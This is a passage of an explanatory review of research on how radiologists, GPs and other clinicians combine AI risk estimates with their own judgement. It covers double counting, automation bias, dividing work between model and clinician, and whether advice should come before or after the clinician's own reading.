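In the second row, the AI has used everything the radiologist used and more, so the radiologist should adopt its figure. In the last row, the radiologist has seen everything behind the AI's 80% and also knows something reassuring, perhaps from the patient's history, that explains the shadow. The AI adds nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 20%. An answer of 43% is much too low in the first two rows, not far off in the third, and much too high in the last. Nobody can tell from the three percentages alone whether the radiologist has given the model too little weight.

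The error in the last row could affect a patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that radiologists typically treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a decision threshold of one in three. A radiologist would therefore not recommend follow-up at a probability of 20% but would at 43%, so the AI would have caused a needless follow-up even though the radiologist gave its evidence only a quarter of its face value.

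### Why double counting does harm and neglect alone does not

Automation neglect cannot by itself lead a clinician to change a better decision to a worse one. Suppose a radiologist correctly works out what the AI adds to their own reading and keeps full weight on that reading, but gives the AI's new evidence only a quarter of the weight it deserves. Their final estimate will lie between their original estimate and the correct one. If this smaller shift crosses the decision threshold, the correct estimate must lie across it too, so the new decision is the better one given all the evidence. Neglect does harm when the radiologist keeps a decision that the AI's evidence should have changed.

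The proof requires d, the weight radiologists give their own judgement, to be exactly 1. At the estimated value of 0.88, a radiologist who sees an AI reading discounts their own judgement slightly, and their estimate moves towards 50%. For example, a radiologist whose estimate was 20% would move to about 23% after seeing an AI reading that carried no evidence. This can tip a borderline decision the wrong way, but the effect is small.

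Signal dependence neglect can do more damage because it can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is still 10%, the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 30%. If the AI's estimate reflects everything the radiologist used plus further evidence against the finding, the correct answer is 30%. But 30% is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts it as further evidence *for* the finding. Under the estimated weights, this radiologist's estimate rises to 59%.

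Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. About 15% of the cases were positive for the two main findings. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, but the researchers calculated that the evidence should have lowered them. The AI's probabilities in this range were also the ones that made radiologists less accurate.

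The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how someone who treated the AI as independent would respond to it. In 25% of them, such a person would move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the radiologists' average error by 9.5 percentage points. In 52%, the person would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the other 22.5%, the person would move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel out, which explains how the radiologists' average accuracy could stay the same even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

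Telling clinicians to trust the model more is therefore risky. A radiologist who gave both sources full weight would be right in the first row of the table above, but in the last row would say 90% when the correct answer was 20%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who trusts the AI more gains more from its new information but also loses more by double-counting the information the two share. The paper recommends training AI to predict what people miss, so that less of the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs.

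*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's, and shows that how much overlap is too much depends on how good the AI is. When the overlap is small, even an imperfect AI helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse, and only a strong one adds enough new information to make up for the double counting. When it is high, one of the two would always do better alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that a case should rarely go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

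### Doubts about the equation

An alternative explanation is legal caution. Radiologists who fear being sued for a missed finding might raise their estimates when the AI rates a finding as likely, but refuse to lower them when it doesn't. The researchers tested the extreme form, in which the radiologist reports either their own probability or the AI's, whichever is higher. This fitted worse than their equation and cannot explain why radiologists correctly lowered their estimates when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely.

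Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents with no medical training to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"), and could then revise their answer. They revised most when the recommendation contradicted a firm belief. The log-odds equation instead predicts larger revisions to middling probabilities than to extreme ones, and two other models fitted the answers better.

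Participants also changed their estimates very little when the AI agreed with them. Those who had already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed it, on average, after an "over 21" recommendation. They should have become more confident if they were treating the AI's advice as independent evidence. This counts against double counting as a general habit, but these participants saw a verbal recommendation without a number, whereas the radiologists saw a probability. The equation may be a better description of people who see a risk score than of people who see a flag.

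### GPs and a cancer risk score

Family doctors get a simpler output, a single probability that the patient has cancer. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) gave 157 GPs in England 20 written descriptions (vignettes) of patients who might have bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated the risk and rated the likelihood of an urgent referral on a five-point scale. The GP then saw the QCancer score, without being told the algorithm's name, and answered both questions again.

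The GPs changed their inclination to refer in 26% of responses (808 of 3,140), but they reversed the decision, from likely to unlikely or the other way round, in only 3% (95). The low reversal rate doesn't by itself show that they neglected the score, because many of their initial decisions already agreed with it. NICE, England's guideline body, uses a risk of 3% as the threshold for urgent referral. Excluding responses in which the GP was uncertain before or after seeing the score, 635 of 2,560 decisions were on the wrong side of that threshold before the GPs saw the score, and 576 were afterwards. This net correction of 59 decisions is better evidence of neglect than the reversal rate, though some of these GPs may have accepted the score and disagreed with the threshold, which few of them seem to have known about.

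The GPs' caution was also uneven. They had overestimated the risk, compared with QCancer, in 70% of responses and underestimated it in 23%. The odds that they would change their inclination to refer were almost three times as high after an underestimate. One GP said of low estimates for patients they would have referred, "I often ignored it". A doctor who does this gives little weight to the algorithm's low estimates but a lot to its high ones.

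Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) looked at why in a second study, *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*. They gave 200 other GPs nine vignettes each, and this time asked them to rate the risk in words, from negligible to high. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the GPs left their referral answer unchanged 75% of the time and their risk rating 65% of the time. The share of answers in line with the NICE threshold rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, mostly because fewer GPs remained uncertain. Among GPs who gave a definite answer both times, it rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

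The GPs then answered questions about their values. Those who saw more benefit to patients in a referral were more likely to refer, and so were those who thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people. Seeing the algorithm did not significantly weaken either influence. This is consistent with GPs using the algorithm to judge the risk and their own values to set the threshold for referral.

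GPs vary widely in the thresholds they say they would accept. The median GP in this study would have referred 33 patients without cancer to find one with it, which is almost exactly the NICE threshold of 3%. But 17% of the GPs would have accepted 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1%. A GP with that threshold could refer a patient whose score is 2% without doubting the score. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the number a GP gave did not reliably predict their referrals.

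### How far the advice lies from the GP's own estimate

Risk estimates are a cleaner measure than referrals of the weight clinicians give a model, because they do not depend on a threshold. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* calculates that the first 157 GPs moved their estimates an average of 54% of the way to QCancer's score. Their estimates were on average 16.5 percentage points from the score before they saw it and 6.4 points from it afterwards. This is a large shift compared with most research on advice, in which people typically stay close to their first answer.

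The GPs' 0.54 is not directly comparable with the radiologists' 0.26, because the first is the share of the distance they moved toward the model's figure and the second is a weight on evidence. In the worked example above, a radiologist with a weight of 0.26 moved from 20% to 43%, which is 38% of the way to the AI's figure. On that measure, the GPs still gave the model more weight than the radiologists did, but the difference is 0.54 against 0.38 rather than 0.54 against 0.26.

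*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* nevertheless treats 0.54 as too low, on the grounds that the best share for an algorithm this good is probably close to 1. That seems right for the vignettes, because the researchers built them around the risk factors that QCancer uses, and the GPs had little information that the algorithm lacked. It is much less clear for a real patient, whom the GP may have known for years. The radiologists benefited from clinical history that their AI did not have, and a GP who always adopted the algorithm's figure would ignore such information.

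The GPs moved further, in percentage points, towards the algorithm's score when it was further from their own estimate, although they closed a slightly smaller share of larger gaps. This helps when the algorithm is right, but it also means that the algorithm's largest errors move GPs the most.

Explaining the algorithm to GPs had no discernible effect on their decisions or on how far they moved their estimates. Half of them had read how its developers built and tested it, and 90% of that half said they would trust it. They also liked it more at the end. Practice may have had more effect. The GPs' unaided estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 points in the second, which took place at least a day later.

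### Confidence, experience and the cost of holding firm

Clinicians who are confident in their own judgement change it less in response to a model. GPs who gave a narrow range around their first estimate changed that estimate less after seeing the score. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners judged images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow the AI.

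More experienced radiologists and pathologists tended to be better at resisting wrong advice. Both results would make sense if experience makes clinicians less likely to change their judgment in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Experienced readers would then be misled less often by a poor model but would also benefit less from a good one.

How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may matter more than how confident they are. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy when they worked without the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between the two gained more from the AI. After adjusting for this gap, less accurate radiologists also gained more. The differences were small, about half a percentage point of accuracy for a typical difference in the gap, and they do not show that teaching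 radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help. But it makes sense that someone who misjudges their own reliability will also misjudge when to take advice.

### Too little weight on average, and bad errors all the same

The evidence that clinicians neglect the model and the evidence that they defer to it conflict less than they appear to, because economists and psychologists define automation bias differently. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias by the economists' definition. But when the AI was uncertain, they also made errors that they would not have made alone, and psychologists call this automation bias.

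An average weight can also hide very different responses. The GPs' average was 0.54, but only 12% of their responses fell near the midpoint between their own estimate and the algorithm's. In 29% they did not change their estimate at all, and in 27% they adopted the algorithm's figure outright. If they treated a badly wrong score the same way, more than a quarter of responses would reproduce the error in full, even though the average weight would still be 0.54. The study included no deliberately wrong scores, however, and GPs might have noticed an absurd one.

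Clinicians also differ in how much they rely on a model. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. On average, radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. A department may therefore need to watch for overreliance two years after installing a model, even if its first concern was that clinicians would ignore it.

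Even when clinicians give the model a uniformly low weight, a wrong output can change their decision, and a more extreme error is more likely to do so because the weight multiplies the evidence and a more confident output carries more of it. Suppose a radiologist considers a patient to be at average risk, 10%, and an AI wrongly gives 95%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to 35.5%, just past the one-in-three threshold, and recommends a follow-up that they would not have considered alone. An AI reading of 60% would have left them at about 22%, well below the threshold.

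Omission errors are harder to explain this way. For the screening model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the absence of a flag should cut the odds of disease to about a tenth. A reader who was 70% sure of a cancer and gave that evidence only a quarter of its weight would still be more than 50% sure and would recall the patient. Yet the English mammogram readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without the software. They may never have been very sure of some of those cancers. But the equation also assumes that the clinician has already formed a judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues ensured by asking about each finding by name. A mammogram reader first has to notice something, and software that affects what the reader notices can cause a miss before the reader has formed any judgement.

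## The view that the fault lies in how work is divided

Clinicians who learn to trust a model less will lose some of its good advice, but trusting it more means accepting more of its errors. Some researchers therefore blame the way work is divided rather than the clinician's attitude. They object that the clinician receives a finished answer and must decide how far to believe it without a quick way to check it.

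Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) responded along these lines to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. They say that what Qazi and colleagues called automation bias is the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning, whatever its source. A mislabelled blood sample or a colleague's mistaken hunch can also lead a competent physician to the wrong diagnosis, but this would not be called a bias towards laboratories or colleagues.

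### Does it matter that a machine gave the advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares erroneous ChatGPT advice only with error-free ChatGPT advice, so the trial can't show whether a machine misleads physicians more than other sources do. An experiment could test this by giving several groups of physicians the same wrong diagnosis and attributing it to a colleague in one group, a textbook in another and a machine in a third. If accuracy fell equally in every group, the machine would be no more misleading than the other sources, but Zwaan and colleagues would be wrong if it fell most in the machine group.

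Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) came closest to running this experiment. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice and made it wrong in two cases. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

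Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it anyway, so a clinician's stated scepticism about AI may offer little protection. Susceptibility varied widely between radiologists, with 28% getting both misleading cases wrong and another 28% getting both right.

In two other experiments, an AI seemed to influence people more than other humans did, but the AI and the humans gave different advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to set drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted them by 70 ml an hour. Only the AI's effect was statistically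 significant. This is weak evidence that the two effects differ, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly because the AI's suggested doses differed from those the other doctors had prescribed.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues found a larger gap outside medicine. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. They sided with a large language model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65%. Here the advisers wrote their own arguments, so the model may simply have argued better. In another of the paper's experiments, talking with the model persuaded people far more than seeing only its answer.

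When advisers give only an opinion and are equally reliable, the AI's advantage seems to disappear. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026), 60 lay people chose between two diagnoses after seeing a symptom and the opinions of up to three advisers. Each adviser, human or AI, was supposedly right two thirds of the time. Participants treated the two kinds of adviser as similarly informative but gave the humans slightly more weight. That extra weight disappeared in a second study, in which the advisers' accuracy varied. Prior attitudes may matter too. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites two studies in which people with a low opinion of AI accepted advice more often when told that it came from a human.

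However, wrong advice from a colleague doesn't always do harm. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues, including Zwaan, gave medical interns referral letters in which the GP suggested a correct diagnosis, an incorrect one or none. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of letter. The interns did consider fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, right or wrong, which could matter later if the patient's condition changed.

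Trust may also build up differently when suggestions come from a machine. Human-factors researchers hold that a reliable machine makes people less watchful. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, an older experiment without AI, found that doctors in specialist training were no more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after a series of correct ones. If a run of correct outputs from a model does make clinicians less watchful, that would be an effect of automation in particular. Nobody seems to have compared suggestions with and without AI in one experiment.

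Qazi and colleagues still use the term "automation bias", which their follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, defines as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output". A physician can meet that definition even if a colleague would have misled them just as badly, so the dispute is partly about terminology. On the substance, Gaube's experiment supports Zwaan and colleagues, because it shows that doctors follow wrong advice from people too. But even if models and colleagues are equally persuasive, a model's errors can do more harm, because a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake for every similar patient in a screening programme.

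### When deference is the better policy

A clinician who defers to a more accurate model will do badly on the cases the model gets wrong but may still do better overall. Suppose the model would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician working alone would be right in 800, including 60 of the 100 that the model gets wrong.

| | Cases | Clinician alone is right | Clinician who always follows the model is right |
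|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 900 | 740 | 900 |
| Model is wrong | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

The clinician makes half as many mistakes overall, but their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong falls from 60% to zero, which would look disastrous in an experiment on automation bias.

Overriding the model in only those 60 cases would be better still, but the clinician doesn't know which they are. The model is right in 160 of the 220 cases where exactly one of the two is right, so overriding it makes sense only when something about the case makes the clinician more likely to be right. Clinicians may have some sense of when this is so. The physicians in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues often followed wrong advice but felt less confident when they did, though the clinicians who used the autism software showed no such drop.

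Real experiments also suggest that the losses can be small compared with the gains. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases before it did more harm than good. For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the break-even error rate is about 58%.

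In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners would have made more correct decisions if they had deferred to the AI more often. Based on the counts in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, about 74% of their final decisions were correct, while the AI's suggestion was correct in more than 80% of cases.

As in the lung pathology trial, clinicians would have made some of the errors they share with a model even without seeing its output. In the simulation reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference of about 17 points, which chance could explain, is a better estimate of the harm from deference than the 57%.

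These calculations count all errors equally, which is wrong in screening. With the AI's help, the students reading X-rays became 4.4 points more accurate overall but 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease, so the improvement came only from the normal images. If the 60 cases lost in the table were all missed cancers and the 160 gained were all avoided false alarms, deference would be the worse policy for anyone who considers a missed cancer more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues put the ratio at about two, and the median GP in the bowel cancer study put it at 33.

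In an August 2026 JAMA commentary, Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla asked why a clinician should be involved at all if the model is better and the clinician can't tell when it is wrong. In the opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they predict that AI alone will provide better care than physicians or physician-AI pairs in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working together helped only where the humans outperformed the model. Better answers on diagnostic tasks are far from proof of healthier patients, and Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution on the basis of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

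### Giving model and clinician separate jobs

A less drastic proposal keeps both the AI and the radiologist but stops asking them to make the same judgement together. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three versions of role separation. In the first, the AI starts the work, such as by collecting the patient's history from electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist starts, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up. In the third, which they call case allocation, the AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and the two share the rest. For example, an AI might clear normal scans and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

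Splitting the steps so that the AI deals only with the records and the radiologist only with the image makes their evidence overlap much less, which leaves the radiologist less to count twice. But the radiologist still relies on the AI. If its summary leaves out an earlier cancer, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

Rajpurkar and Topol present this as a framework to test. They call for pilot programmes in working clinics, with openly shared results. They also want a new way of certifying AI systems for clinical use, which they think no agency can handle alone. They expect hospitals to mix the three versions. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and have doctors go first when the centre is teaching trainees. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest in the field because he co-founded a company, which Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge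 imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* identifies as a2z Radiology AI.

### Which X-rays should go to whom

The most detailed evidence for case allocation comes from Agarwal and colleagues, whose team included Rajpurkar. They used their chest X-ray experiment to work out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's probability. Their rule looks only at that probability and picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

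expected cost = m × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. The decision loss counts a missed finding as 1 and a false alarm as 0.5, as the radiologists recommended. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI's costs nothing. Since nobody knows the right value of m, the researchers tried a wide range.

If a missed finding costs $100, a radiologist is worth the $10 only if they reduce the loss by at least one missed finding in every ten patients. Radiologists working alone incur a total loss of about 12.4 per 100 cases, so a reduction that large is hard to achieve, and the AI decides almost everything. If a missed finding costs $10,000, a radiologist has to prevent only one missed finding in every 1,000 patients, and accuracy matters far more than time.

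The analysis concentrates on cloudy areas in the lungs. For this finding, radiologists are involved in 51% of cases when m is high enough, and they decide most of those without seeing the AI's output. The AI decides the other 49% alone. It did best where it gave a low probability, outperforming even radiologists who had its help. Radiologists were better where the AI was uncertain. The most accurate division reduced errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided.

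This result depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence. If they had given the AI's output its proper weight and allowed for the overlap with their own reading, the AI would have decided only 21% of cases alone, at an assumed cost of $10,000 per missed finding, and radiologists with AI would have taken the rest. Training that corrected those mistakes would therefore remove most of the case for having the AI and radiologists work on separate cases. A department would also have difficulty giving the AI only to radiologists who benefit, because neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists were among the 48% who improved with it on average.

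The rule also treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who still has to open an X-ray to look at the heart saves little time by leaving the lungs to the AI. CheXpert is also an old program. A better one would presumably handle more of the cases, and one that left radiologists less new information to add might handle nearly all of them.

### What separation gives up

When a model decides alone, nobody is there to catch its errors. In the screening example, clinicians who missed as much as the English mammogram readers would still find about two of the six patients whom the model failed to flag, though they would have to read some 4,700 unflagged cases for each patient they found. The check is weak and takes a lot of work, but it still has some value, and without it a programme would also find it harder to notice that the model had got worse.

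AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that keeping a human in the loop assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. The American Medical Association still insists on human involvement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Alternatively, the model could check the clinician. Rodman, one of the critics of Qazi's trial, told Narang (2026) that diagnostic models were more like "a second set of eyes", and that deploying them would not by itself improve patient care.

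Allocation can also go wrong because the model lacks clinical context. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a persistent cough points towards pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. CheXpert uses only the image, so its probability can't show which patients have a history that would change the reading. A rule based on that probability may send such a patient to the AI alone, without a radiologist who would have read the notes. Newer models can use notes as well as images, which weakens this objection where a hospital gives them access to the full record.

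Allocation also does not fully remove the model's influence on the cases it passes on. In the screening example, about 0.6% of people screened have the disease, compared with nearly 10% of those flagged. A clinician who reads only flagged cases soon learns to expect more disease, so the referral itself acts as advice. The radiologists in the experiment did not have that knowledge when they read unaided, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that allocation could change people's expectations about the cases they receive.

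Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. A physician who followed bad advice at least saw the patient or the scan and could have acted differently. If an AI clears a scan that no physician opens, whoever chose the system and set its threshold decided months earlier to trust it. It may be fairer to blame them than a clinician who had 20 seconds to disagree, but the hospital or the manufacturer would have to accept that blame.

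Patients unlike those in the training data pose the most serious problem for allocation by confidence. Challen and colleagues warn that a usually reliable system may confidently give such a patient a low risk of cancer. The rule would then leave the case to the AI, because it doesn't involve a radiologist when the predicted probability is low. Sending every unusual or complicated case to a clinician would not fully solve the problem. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI that gave good advice overall did worse on complex cases, but physicians working without it chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions on such cases (47%). Some patients will be hard for both the AI and clinicians, and any rule for dividing the work must still assign them.

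## Whether the model should speak before or after the clinician

Unless a department completely separates the model's work from the clinician's, each patient gets both a model output and a clinician's judgement. The software's designers have to decide whether the clinician sees the output before making that judgement (model-first) or after (clinician-first).

The case for early advice is that doctors think of diagnoses quickly. Within seconds of hearing a complaint, a doctor usually has one or a few in mind, and these influence what they ask next and how they interpret the answers. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, cite an earlier study in which GPs thought aloud as they worked. Those who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at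 the end. A list of possible diagnoses at that point might prompt a GP to ask about one they had not considered. Later on, the GP has gathered mainly information relevant to their first idea, and may have settled on it.

Showing the model's advice first risks anchoring, the tendency of judgements to stay close to the first answer people see. A clinician who starts from the model's answer may look for evidence that supports it, and nobody will know what they would have concluded alone. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, a 2026 article on medical training, raises this concern about learners and proposes that they work out their own list of diagnoses before using AI to challenge it. The article describes this proposal as a concept not yet validated by experiment.

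### Lists shown before the first question

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested both orders with 297 GPs in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, so a patient with ovarian cancer might seem to have irritable bowel syndrome. The GP read a short introduction and then asked for more information, and a researcher on the phone sent the answers to their screen.

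One group worked unaided. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group asked their questions, entered a diagnosis and a plan, and then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their answers. The full list always included the correct diagnosis, but it was in random order and had no probabilities, so it served as a reminder of the possibilities without indicating which was correct.

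The GPs were right in 63% of cases unaided, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early group's improvement over the unaided group was statistically significant. This does not show that early advice is better than late advice, because the researchers compared each aided group only with the unaided one. The confidence intervals for the two aided groups overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%), so chance could explain the four-point gap.

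In the 2017 follow-up, Kostopoulou and colleagues tested early lists with actors as patients. Thirty-four GPs each used their usual record system to see six actors and, on a later day, a prototype to see six others. As soon as the GP typed in the reason for the visit, the prototype displayed a list of diagnoses, with the most common first, and reordered it as the GP entered symptoms and signs. Correct diagnoses rose from 101 of 204 (49.5%) to 119 of 204 (58.3%), with no significant increase in tests or consultation length.

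The prototype also changed how GPs worked. They entered about 12 symptoms and signs per patient, compared with fewer than two in their usual system, where most had written their notes after the patient left. A later analysis found that GPs working unaided had recorded mainly observations related to their final diagnosis, while those using the prototype had also recorded others as they explored alternatives. Supporters of early advice would expect this. However, entering findings one at a time may have helped regardless of what the list contained, and no group in the study received the list late. The GPs' average certainty also rose from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, although more than four in ten of their diagnoses were still wrong.

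Newer tools give advice throughout the conversation. The system in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* listens to doctor and patient and displays diagnoses and further questions as they talk. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the system and 62% without it. The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 57% with the system and 48% without it, a difference that chance could explain. This study did not test late advice either, and one author works for the system's maker.

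### An early list and a late list from the same program

A Canadian study found that late advice was slightly better. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, gave 16 written cases to 67 medical students, 62 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 61 practising physicians. They used Isabel, a commercial program that takes a few symptoms in ordinary words and returns a list of diagnoses. The early group used it knowing only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then read the rest of the case. The late group read the whole case before using it. Both groups listed every possible diagnosis they thought relevant and revised their lists after each step.

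Isabel helped by a similar amount whether it was used early or late. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 12% to 19% with early use and from 21% to 30% with late use. By the end, 30% of the late group's lists included the correct diagnosis, compared with 25% of the early group's, a statistically significant difference. Early use had added more diagnoses to the lists (an average of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for late use), but most of the extra ones were wrong.

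The late group's lists from just before they opened Isabel are a useful comparison because they had by then read the whole case without help. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis.

| | Whole case, no Isabel | Isabel early, then whole case | Whole case, then Isabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
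| All | 21% | 25% | 30% |

Practising physicians who had used Isabel early ended up no better than those who had not yet used it. They would apparently have thought of the same diagnoses anyway once they read the details. Students did gain from early use. Each of these groups had only 30 to 37 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, and part of the gain from late use may have come from looking at the case again.

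Early suggestions could help less here than in the GP trial because everyone read the same case details whatever was on their list, so a new idea could not lead to a new question. The late users also had more information to enter into Isabel. They could add its suggestions to their lists without giving anything up, whereas GPs in the late group of the GP trial had to replace a diagnosis they had already submitted. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that this last difference may explain why late advice worked in their study but not in the GP trial.

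### When the list contains the clinician's own diagnosis

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tried to explain why early lists of diagnostic suggestions had made GPs more accurate. They expected the lists to make GPs less certain of their first idea and so more willing to look further. In three online experiments, GPs read a short description, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty. Some then saw a list before receiving more information. This timing is intermediate, because the GPs had already committed to a diagnosis but had not yet investigated.

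In the first experiment, 194 GPs changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. In the second, 248 GPs could request up to seven further findings, which the researchers had chosen to favour no particular diagnosis. They requested about as many with the list as without it (4.4 and 4.2) and changed their diagnosis slightly less often (15% and 19%). Chance could explain all these differences. The only significant effect was that GPs who had seen the list thought the findings gave more support to their first diagnosis, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

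The researchers suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. For the third experiment, they recruited new GPs and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among GPs who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% changed it. In the second experiment, 9.4% of such GPs changed it after seeing a list that included it, compared with 18.0% of those who saw no list. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may therefore halve the chance that GPs rethink it, while a list of only alternatives had no measurable effect.

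This evidence is only suggestive. The GPs in the third experiment were a separate sample, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to one list or the other. Keeping the first diagnosis was also not a mistake when the further findings were meant to be uninformative, so the experiment cannot show that entrenchment led to wrong diagnoses. If the effect is real, it will be hard to prevent through software design, because the software would have to identify the GP's own idea to leave it out, and that idea will often be right.

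### Confidence in the first diagnosis

Confidence had a much more consistent effect than the list did. In all three experiments, GPs who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty on the ten-point scale went with about 8% fewer requests for information and reduced odds of changing the diagnosis, by about a third. More certain GPs also saw more support for their diagnosis in the same findings and named fewer alternatives.

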